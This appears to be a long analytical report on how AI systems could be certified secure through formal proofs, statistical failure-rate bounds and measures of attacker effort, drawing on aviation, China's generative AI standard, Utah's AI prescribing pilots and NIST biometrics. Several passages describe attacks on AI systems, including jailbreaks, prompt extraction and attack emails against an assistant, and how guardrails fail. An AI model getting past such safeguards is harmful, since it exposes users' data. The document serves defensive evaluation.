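Auditors have already accepted this kind of evidence for ordinary software. In *Continuous Compliance* (2020), Kellogg, Schäf and colleagues, several of whom worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), report on an experiment there. One control required encryption keys to be at least 256 bits long. To show compliance, developers used to search their code for places that created keys and send the auditors screenshots or links. The auditors then read a random sample.

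AWS replaced this with a verification tool that works out what values each variable can have and reports any key that it cannot show to be long enough. The tool ran whenever a developer changed the code, and a failure blocked the release. Developers sometimes had to add a short note, for instance that a function accepts only the value 256, and the tool then checked every use of the function against the note. They needed nine such notes in 107,628 lines of code.

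External auditors accepted the tool's results in place of manual code audits for seven core AWS services. The tool also revealed that four services had sent auditors incomplete evidence during manual audits, because their developers had not realised that some parts of the code were relevant. One auditor said the tool "eliminates a lot of the trust" that auditors had placed in engineering teams. The time savings were modest, however, with one team reporting that it saved two hours every six months.

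The proof was narrow, because a key can be long enough and still be stored where anyone can read it. The tool checked only Java code, and it could itself contain bugs. The auditors were willing to trust the tool without inspecting it, much as they trust a compiler.

Kellogg and colleagues think verification suits compliance because auditors' controls already have to be simple enough for a stranger to check by reading the code. For example, a control for the email assistant could require every piece of code that can send a message to call the policy check first, and a tool could prove compliance without examining the model.

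The Common Criteria, an international standard that governments use to certify products such as smart cards and operating systems, requires formal proofs at the top two of its seven levels of assurance. At the lower levels, a developer can describe the design in ordinary language. At level 6, the developer must also provide a formal model of the security policy and prove that the model never reaches an insecure state. Level 7 adds a formal specification and high-level design, and a proof that the two correspond.

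These proofs replace a less formal argument that the design enforces the policy, but evaluators at level 7 still test the product and try to break into it. The standard does not require a proof about every line of code, so a program certified at level 7 could still have a bug that was not in its design.

In aviation, proof can replace some tests. DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and DO-333, a supplement from 2011, explains how a developer can use formal methods to meet it. For example, a proof that a function meets its detailed requirements can replace tests of that function. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for part of the A380's software. DO-333 still requires some testing on the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about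 a program assumes that the hardware works as described.

The method in DO-333 is optional, and most products are never submitted for evaluation at the highest Common Criteria levels. So these precedents show that a company can have a proof accepted, but not that auditors generally expect one.

### Whether AI has made proof cheaper

Few companies have used formal verification, mainly because it took experts so long. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) argued that AI would make formal verification more common. A language model can safely write proofs even though it makes things up, because a small program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof. The model can then try again.

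According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the core of Lean's checker in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in the others. An auditor could therefore guard against checker bugs by running a proof through more than one version, without having to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

Results from 2026 support Kleppmann's prediction, especially for cryptographic software. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system verified a widely used library in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The original developers had needed three people for five months. If each person cost $10,000 a month, their work cost more than 300 times as much as the AI's. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because it started with a written description of what each public function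 should do. The proof also did not cover timing leaks, in which the time a calculation takes can reveal a secret key.

Other projects have had similarly low costs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average at a few dollars per line of code, with wide variation. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents proved every theorem in a benchmark of programming problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. If the email assistant's interpreter had 5,000 lines and verification cost $3 a line, the company would pay $15,000. It would have to write the interpreter in a language the tools support, and the proofs might be harder than those for cryptography.

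Larger programs still take considerable work to verify. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The agents worked for 2,153 hours in total, and the researchers gave them 6,058 prompts. Many were brief requests to finish a particular proof, but the long ones told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

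In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified the core cryptographic code of Signal, whose protocol also protects WhatsApp messages. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. When the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved that each faulty version was insecure. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the proof covers the compiled program that the processor runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler to translate the source code correctly.

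That would also help an auditor check that a vendor's proof is about the program it sells, by comparing a hash of the verified file with a hash of the installed one. But the Signal project covered only parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and DeepMind did not disclose the project's cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

Some of the largest projects prove less ambitious properties. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to check 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Claude found hundreds of hidden bugs and proved that 239 functions through which other programs use these libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs, which ran to about 180 million lines, apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux.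 They also don't rule out failures other than crashes, such as sending a file to the wrong person.

AI also makes it easier to keep a proof up to date. An old proof does not automatically apply to changed code, so a company that updates its interpreter every week needs a new proof every week. In the Anthropic project, Claude fixed bugs and then produced new proofs for the corrected software. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's main cryptographic library, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

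Specifications remain the main difficulty, as they are for proofs about the model itself. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open how far its results apply to customers' software, where people must write the specifications from scratch.

AI can also write specifications. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real programs, produced with almost no human labour, and bugs found in a drone's autopilot. But June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof might specify a property that is easy to prove and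 miss the one that matters. The checker would accept the proof, so an auditor would still have to read the specification.

Verified code also runs on top of other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a data compression program. The tester found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that runs beneath the program. According to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code, and the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered. The proofs worked very well, but an attacker could have exploited the code they didn't cover.

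### How far the third premise holds

Premise 3 is that proof can show that a security control works in every case. This is true of some of the email assistant's controls. A company could prove that the assistant never sends text from a customer's file to anyone outside that customer's contact list unless an employee approves the message. The proof would hold for every email an attacker might write, as long as the labels are right and the hardware and supporting software work as assumed. No published proof appears to cover a complete assistant of this kind, from the policy down to the compiled code. But each part resembles something researchers have already done, and proofs have become cheap enough that cost is no longer a good reason to dismiss the idea.

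The premise fails for controls that depend on what a text means. Nobody can currently prove that the assistant's summaries are fair, that it recognises a fraudulent request, or that an employee will not approve one. A company that wants to rely on proof therefore has to design the assistant so that such mistakes cannot cause serious harm.

How much a strict policy limits an assistant depends on its job. An assistant that summarises mail for staff can follow the policy and still be useful. But if an assistant's job is to refund customers who ask by email, the policy would block every payment, because an outsider's message prompted it. The company would then need an employee to approve every refund, or it would have to let the software pay small ones without approval and accept that some will go to fraudsters.

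## Certifying an upper bound on the failure rate

A company that lets software pay small refunds without approval accepts that some will go to fraudsters, and a regulator will want to know how many. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose certifying AI systems with statistics instead of proof. An authority first decides how often a system may fail. A test then calculates an upper bound on how often it fails, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit.

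The authority must also define the inputs the certificate covers, such as photographs with a certain amount of glare or questions with slightly different wording. This approach follows aviation, where a function as critical as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour. Because the limit and the range of inputs are public, anyone can repeat the test and confirm or overturn the certificate. Levy and Perl contrast this with approval logs and compliance officers, which provide no testable claim about the system's behaviour. The test also doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an outside assessor could run it on a vendor's proprietary system.

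### How the test works

The test uses two existing tools. RoMA (Levy and Katz, 2021) measures how robust a network is to small random changes to one input, and gRoMA combines the results for many inputs. Levy and Katz designed RoMA for networks that choose between fixed labels, as the vial inspector does. The factory would follow four steps to find out how often random noise would make the inspector accept a particular cracked vial.

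1. Software makes, say, 1,000 copies of the photograph and randomly changes each pixel value by up to a fixed amount.
2. The model gives each copy a confidence score for every possible verdict. The software records the highest score for a wrong verdict, which is normally the runner-up. A copy counts as a failure only if this score exceeds a threshold such as 60%, because the system should warn its operator when its confidence is low.
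3. The Anderson–Darling test checks whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, the software replaces each score *x* with (*x*^*λ* − 1)/*λ*, choosing *λ* to make the results as close to normal as possible. This is the Box–Cox transformation. If the new scores also fail the check, RoMA stops without a result.
4. From the mean and standard deviation of the scores, the software calculates how much of the bell curve lies beyond the threshold. That share is the estimated failure rate.

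For one image in Levy and Katz's experiments, the wrong-label scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of the altered copies would be confident mistakes.

At 4%, the software could simply have counted the mistakes. The bell curve is useful when mistakes are so rare that 1,000 copies contain none, but it is also hardest to trust then. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 scores from a normal distribution is typically a little over three standard deviations above it. The normality check therefore has no data near the threshold. The scores also cannot be exactly normal, because they must lie between 0 and 1. Fewer than 13% of the images in the experiments had normal scores before the transformation,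 and even with it, RoMA gave no result for 10% to 18% of its queries.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend the method to a whole category, such as all cracked vials. The software draws a sample of photographs from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the model classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average is likely to be from the true one. For *n* independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by *t* or more is at most

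2*e*^(−2*nt*²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, *t* is 0.01 and the expression has to equal 0.05. That gives *n* = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 samples. Halving the margin requires four times as many samples. The zero-failure formula can put a failure rate below 1% with only 299 samples, but only if none of them fails. Hoeffding's inequality applies whatever the results are.

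The gRoMA experiment used just 100 images per category and allowed a margin of five percentage points. For a sample of that size, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 13.6 points at 95% confidence. The paper reported a much stronger result because it assumed that the scores would stay within five standard deviations of their average. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the values cannot cross, but values can fall outside a range estimated from a bell curve.

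The scores also leave out the model's existing mistakes, because gRoMA skips any image that the model gets wrong even without alterations. The network in the experiment classified 93.7% of test images correctly, yet its robustness scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. A factory would have to report both figures, or an inspector might think the model was wrong less than 1% of the time.

### How accurate the estimates are

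Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with Exact Count, a program that keeps dividing the range of inputs into smaller regions until it can classify each as safe or unsafe. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact results. On five of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the accuracy and speed together, but they were measured on different networks, and the comparison does not show how accurate RoMA was on ACAS Xu.

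The six artificial networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs. An estimation error of one percentage point matters little at those rates, but it is ten million times the aviation limit. RoMA estimated a failure rate slightly below the true one on four of the six networks, so its estimates are not upper bounds without an added margin for error.

Scores from language models are not always normally distributed. The same researchers tested two versions of a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normal for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normal even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against exact figures of 94.61% and 93.84%, but the researchers knew this only because they could try every possible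 single-letter error.

Levy and Perl accept that close estimates are not enough for a certificate when the normality check fails. They suggest either testing every input or certifying a narrower range, such as word substitutions, and stating clearly that the certificate does not cover the rest. A certificate for word substitutions alone would be accurate, but it would not cover the typing errors that customers make. The email assistant has a more basic problem, because it writes free text instead of choosing between labels and so gives RoMA no runner-up verdict to record.

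The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact bound on the failure rate for any number of failures in independent trials. The zero-failure formula is its simplest case. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, prefers this method because the usual bell-curve (normal) approximation is unreliable when the failure rate is near zero. If 299 test emails produced no leaks, that approximation would give a margin of error of zero, even though the assistant could still leak.

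In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the exact method to repeated replies to a single prompt. They also search for harmful replies and add up the model's probabilities of producing them. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm for that prompt, as long as the program that labels replies as harmful is right. An auditor could therefore refute a vendor's claim that a prompt produces harm less than once in a million times by finding harmful replies with a combined probability of two in a million. But another prompt could have a completely different rate.

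### One failure in a billion hours

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. They adopt the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it between three causes of failure: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. If *P*ᵢ is the probability of failure under condition *i*, and *w*ᵢ is how often the car meets that condition, the system passes if

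*w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + *w*₃*P*₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹

If a car's lens is scratched 1% of the time, the car could fail 100 times as often with a scratched lens as it could under noise that is always present, for the same share of the total risk. This is a sensible way to turn one limit into separate targets for engineers. But the case study reports no measurements, so it doesn't show that any braking system would pass.

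It also compares a probability per image with a limit per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every misread image counted as a failure, misreading one image in a billion would cause a failure about every 28,000 hours, far more often than the limit allows.

The number of images is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many images a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence. It requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million images a second. The zero-failure formula needs only about 4.6 billion images, but it applies only if there are no failures among them.

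Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. If a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−*rT*). To show with 95% confidence that *r* is below 10⁻⁹, a tester has to run the system without a failure until this probability, calculated at *r* = 10⁻⁹, falls to 0.05. That takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years.

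Two papers from 1993 applied this to life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one copy fail, and 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who knows only that a system has run for a billion hours without failing should give it just even odds of running another billion without failing.

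Other evidence can shorten the test, but it has to be very strong. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The observer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins. A proof or a long record with very similar systems might justify such a belief, but a new version of a language model has neither.

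Aviation does not certify its software by measuring such rates either. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the limit of 10⁻⁹ for airliners excluded software faults, and regulators relied instead on the development process in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. So the industry that Levy and Perl take as their model has a numerical limit for whole systems but uses other evidence for software, the part that most resembles an AI model.

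Faster computers have made more testing possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers could now simulate very long tests, but that the main doubt would then be whether the software judging the results was right. A company could pay to run billions of emails through its assistant, but something would have to decide whether each reply leaked a file. If another language model did this, its error rate would probably be far higher than one in a billion.

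Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on what testing could show, because the limit depends on the system and the money available. Testing can show that a system meets a moderate failure rate. For example, about 30,000 test emails without a leak would put the assistant's leak rate below one in 10,000 for similar emails.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to go further by extrapolating. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. Their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts could help a developer find problems before launch, but a certificate based on them would depend on the trend continuing.

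### A certificate that leaves out attackers

Levy and Perl explicitly exclude malicious attacks. Like aviation engineers, they treat failures as random events, such as a scratch on a lens. Levy and Katz defend this choice for aircraft, which are more likely to meet random disturbances than inputs designed to fool them.

Because of the exclusion, RoMA's estimate can't serve as a security certificate. RoMA estimates what share of small changes would cause a mistake, but an attacker needs only one, so the vial inspector could meet a limit of one in a billion and still be easy to fool. Someone with a copy of the inspector can adjust a photograph step by step, keeping each change that raises the score for the wrong verdict, instead of trying changes at random.

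Likewise, a certificate for the email assistant might truthfully state that typing errors make it choose the wrong recipient in fewer than one email in 1,000, but it would not cover a thief's email. Levy and Perl suggest that their certificate could serve as evidence under Article 15 of the AI Act, but it could not show resistance to attacks because they exclude attacks from its scope.

Testing with attacks instead of random changes only partly solves this. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the share of attacks missed by a guardrail, a model that screens inputs for another system. Its proof assumes that the attacks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the bound holds only while attackers use the same mix of methods as in the test.

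### Who may set the limit

Levy and Perl argue that an acceptable failure rate for AI is a value judgement, which public authorities should make openly before anyone runs the test. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates for the sake of getting around and does not guarantee that every driver below it is safe. They add that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate this way for high-risk AI, although China has set numerical pass rates for generative models. Littlewood and Strigini likewise described the choice of an acceptable risk as a socio-political decision that technical evidence cannot settle.

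This is right for a system that mainly puts other people at risk. If the email assistant leaks a medical file, the patient suffers most of the harm, so the company should not be the only one to decide how many leaks are tolerable. A published limit would at least give patients something to object to. But it may take years to agree on, and an assistant that reads medical records needs a different limit from one that reads delivery notes.

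Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, offer a quicker alternative. Their software runs 43 checks before and after a company releases an AI system, and links each result to an article of the AI Act. For robustness, the provider sets its own pass mark but has to record where it came from:

pass mark = the higher of (floor) and (claimed rate − tolerated drop)

The claimed rate comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose a provider claims that its assistant resists 97% of test attacks. If the provider tolerates a drop of two percentage points and uses a floor of 90%, the pass mark is 95%. An assessor who thinks this is too low can challenge any of the three numbers.

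Under this formula, a provider can lower its pass mark by claiming less. A claim of only 92% would give a pass mark of 90%. The floor therefore matters most, and someone other than the provider should set it. The check also compares the measured rate with the pass mark without allowing for sampling error. An assistant that resisted 190 of 200 attacks would just meet a pass mark of 95%, although its true failure rate on similar attacks could be as high as 8.3% at 95% confidence. It would fail under Levy and Perl's rule, which requires the upper bound on the failure rate to be within the limit.

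Paul and Nandy tried their system on two products. The first, a chatbot for regulated financial advice, had never been tested against attacks. Of 200 attempts, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. The system found all eight problems that a manual audit had found, and cut the work from 72 hours to 18. The second product, a generator of marketing text, had a safety filter that stopped 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of 150 misleading claims written to be technically true. A pass mark therefore means little unless the authority also decides what goes into the test.

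### What an update does to the certificate

Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a developer has to renew the certificate whenever it makes a material change to the system or puts it to a new use. The developer tests the new version against the same limit and range of inputs, which is fairly inexpensive because the tests are automated. The developer cannot simply reuse the old results because, as Littlewood and Strigini noted, even a bug fix can introduce a worse fault. They added that testing can rule this out only if the new version runs for a long time.

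What counts as a change is not always obvious. The chatbot in Paul and Nandy's first case looked up answers in a collection of documents that the company rebuilt every week. After three rebuilds, the chatbot's rate of made-up answers had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model was the same. Their software compares hashes of the documents and checks for new prompts, changes to the model and shifts in its output. The mildest signals trigger an automatic retest within four hours, and discovering a new capability triggers a full reassessment.

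Frequent retesting makes it more likely that a system with too high a failure rate will eventually pass. A test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure rate is just above the limit. If a developer makes 20 slightly different versions of such a system and tests each one separately, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 64%. The developer could then release that version with a valid-looking certificate.

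An authority can prevent this by requiring developers to report every attempt and making the test stricter as the number of attempts grows. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* uses the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 99.75% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1% would then take 597 clean trials per candidate instead of 299, a small added burden when software can run the tests overnight.

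### Measuring the attacker's effort

For deliberate attacks, the attacker's effort in hours or money may be a better measure than a failure rate, as in FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a jailbreak. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) traces this idea to the "work factor" in classical security, the amount of computing an attacker needs to break a system whose design is known. It points out that success rates after a fixed number of attempts can hide large differences in effort, since one attempt may be a copied sentence and another may take hours of computing.

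The calculation is similar to the one for rare failures. Suppose skilled testers attack the email assistant for 3,000 hours without success. If successes come at a constant rate, that rate is below about one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. An equally skilled attacker who gives up after 40 hours would then have at most about a 4% chance of success.

The assumption of equal skill is the weak point. FAR.AI's cost estimates assume a random search through combinations of known techniques (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). On the two weaker models, experts who chose the combinations found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks. The tests also left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's replies, and these could be cheaper.

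An estimate of attacker effort also has to account for attackers who share their work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this with a simulation. Its inputs are the probability that an attacker succeeds after a given time, with and without safeguards, how long attackers persist, how many there are and how much damage each success causes. On a chosen day in the simulation, someone releases a universal jailbreak. From then on, attackers already at work progress as quickly as they would have without safeguards, and the estimated yearly damage rises.

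An auditor of the email assistant should ask for both its failure rate, which better measures the risk of accidental leaks, and the effort needed to break it, which better measures the risk from attacks. The effort figure should come with a date and a list of the methods the testers used. It would stop being valid as soon as someone published an attack email that works.

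## Where regulators already accept error rates

Draft Annex 22's accuracy metrics and auditors' use of samples are evidence against the unstated premise of the argument for proof, that regulators and auditors will accept nothing else. Some regulators go further and publish the error rate a system is allowed to have. One such rule covers generative models, and others cover security controls that thieves try to defeat. But an error rate measured in ordinary use reveals little about how a system performs under attack, so the usefulness of each rate as security evidence depends on what it measures and how it is tested.

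### China's pass mark for generative AI

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, and sets basic requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. Officials can use it when they register services that might shape public opinion. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, so a model can pass even if up to 10% of them fail. The risks include inciting the overthrow of the state, gender discrimination, disclosing trade secrets and giving unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine.

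An appendix, which the standard offers "for reference", explains how to run the tests.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the outputs | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

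The last test prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. It includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, which a cautious provider might prefer its model to avoid. The provider must update all the question banks at least monthly, so a model trained to pass last year's questions would not necessarily pass this year's.

The appendix does not account for sampling error. A model that fails on 100 of 1,000 questions passes, although its true failure rate on similar questions could be as high as 11.7% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% would require no more than about 84 failures. A model that answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse would also pass, but its true rate could be as high as about 7.6%.

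The standard deals with attackers separately and sets no numerical threshold for them. Providers must continuously monitor user input to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. An assessor checks that the provider has a monitoring system, a method of detecting malicious inputs, and logs. The provider must also warn users that it will suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters illegal material, which limits how many attempts an attacker gets from one account. A company could meet all these requirements even if its email assistant leaked files to a skilled attacker.

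The Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's title can mean safety or security. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents, not sabotage. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* also doubts how far Chinese companies will follow such standards while they rush to release new models. The standard is good evidence that a government will put a tolerable failure rate for generative AI in writing, but weaker evidence of how strictly officials apply it.

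### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

In Utah, a company has to show a low enough error rate before its AI may work with less supervision. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an app prescribes treatments to adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from a list of eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It cannot prescribe pills or make up a treatment, so its output is closer to the vial inspector's verdict than to the email assistant's free text.

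Normally, only a licensed clinician can prescribe these drugs, but Utah agreed not to enforce that rule against Nolla during the pilot. The state's medical licensing board had objected to an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called each such agreement "a controlled test" of safety and governance. The state kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

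In a Utah pilot, physicians approve the Nolla app's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. From then until about the 500th patient, the app sends prescriptions without prior approval and physicians review every case afterwards. After that, they check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay reports monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions.

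When the app reaches the next number of patients, it must meet two requirements in the agreement before it can advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). At least 95% of its prescriptions must match the reviewing physician's decision, and it must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and needs a physician immediately. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* gives pregnancy and a weakened immune system as examples of conditions that disqualify patients.

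Neither condition provides strong statistical evidence at this scale. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10.2% at 95% confidence. The strength of the evidence from zero missed hard stops depends on how many patients have one. If ten do and the app catches them all, it might still miss up to 26% of similar patients. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. How much this adds to the evidence depends on how many of those cases contained a hard stop.

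A match with the physician also doesn't mean that the prescription was right, because physicians disagree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies to publish both how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. A 95% target is demanding if two dermatologists would agree on only 93% of these cases, but lenient if they would agree on 99%.

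Utah sets stricter requirements when a mistake could do more harm. In another pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The AI has to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass the case to a clinician if it detects, for example, a risk of suicide.

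The final stage of Nolla's pilot relies on monitoring, which can be slow to reveal a new problem. If physicians check one prescription in ten at random, a new kind of mistake has to occur seven times before they are more likely than not to have seen it. Nolla must also report harmful side effects to the state within 24 hours and send it monthly data. The agreement does not protect the company from lawsuits.

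The numbers don't account for dishonest patients. The state tries to make a product fail before signing an agreement, but a patient could still hide a pregnancy or send someone else's photograph. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling. This makes the lenient threshold easier to defend, except for the patients the exclusions are meant to protect. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects to any AI practising medicine by itself and doubts that it can meet the very high standards that apply to people.

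### Medical software with a known miss rate

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA approval, a federal requirement that a state cannot waive. Approval would not require a proof, since the FDA has for years authorised diagnostic software based on its measured accuracy, including software that makes a decision without a doctor.

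In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The software tells a clinic either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Before the trial, the researchers set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

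The software missed about one in eight of the people it should have referred. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so its true sensitivity could have been below the goal. The software would therefore have failed under Levy and Perl's proposal.

The FDA could reasonably accept this miss rate because many people with diabetes never get their eyes examined, and a test that finds most cases is better for them than no test. The disease also usually develops slowly, so the clinic has a second chance to catch it at the test a year later. But the miss rate comes from a trial in which patients wanted the software to work and nobody was trying to make a diseased eye look healthy.

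### Face and fingerprint login

Face and fingerprint logins are statistical controls that have to withstand attackers. A face login, for example, stores a mathematical description of the owner's face and compares every new image with it. Two images of the same face are never identical, so the system accepts any image that is similar enough, occasionally including a stranger's. The *false-match rate* is the share of strangers' attempts that the system accepts. Engineers can lower it by requiring a closer match, but then the system rejects the owner more often.

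NIST sets the rules for logging in to US government services. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current version of SP 800-63B, sorts logins into three levels of assurance, and attackers need better capabilities and more resources to defeat a higher level. When NIST drafted this version, it lowered the maximum false-match rate for biometrics from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

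Laboratories can test this with the zero-failure formula. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook for an industry certification programme, calls its approximate form the "rule of 3". To show a rate below one in 10,000, a laboratory needs about 30,000 comparisons between different people without a false match. It can get these from 246 volunteers, since comparing them all with one another gives 30,135 pairs. The pairs are not fully independent, however, because one volunteer with a very ordinary face could match several others.

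The false-match rate measures how often a system accepts strangers who present their own faces, but a determined thief would use a photograph or a mask. NIST's August 2024 draft, as quoted in a comment from the face-recognition vendor FaceTec, said that systems should detect such fakes and that tests should show they accept fewer than 15% of them. The draft would thus have allowed a failure rate up to 1,500 times higher for fakes than for chance matches. If each attempt with a fake had an independent 15% chance of success, a thief with five attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

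FaceTec asked NIST to require that systems detect fakes and that their rate of accepting fakes be zero. No test could confirm a rate of zero, because a system that rejected all 100 fakes in a test might still accept up to 3% of similar ones, and possibly far more of a new kind of mask.

NIST accepts such a high rate because its guidelines allow a biometric login only in combination with a physical device that belongs to the user, such as a phone. A thief has to steal the phone and make a convincing fake of its owner's face, then do both again for the next victim. But someone who finds an email that works against an AI assistant can send the same email to other victims.

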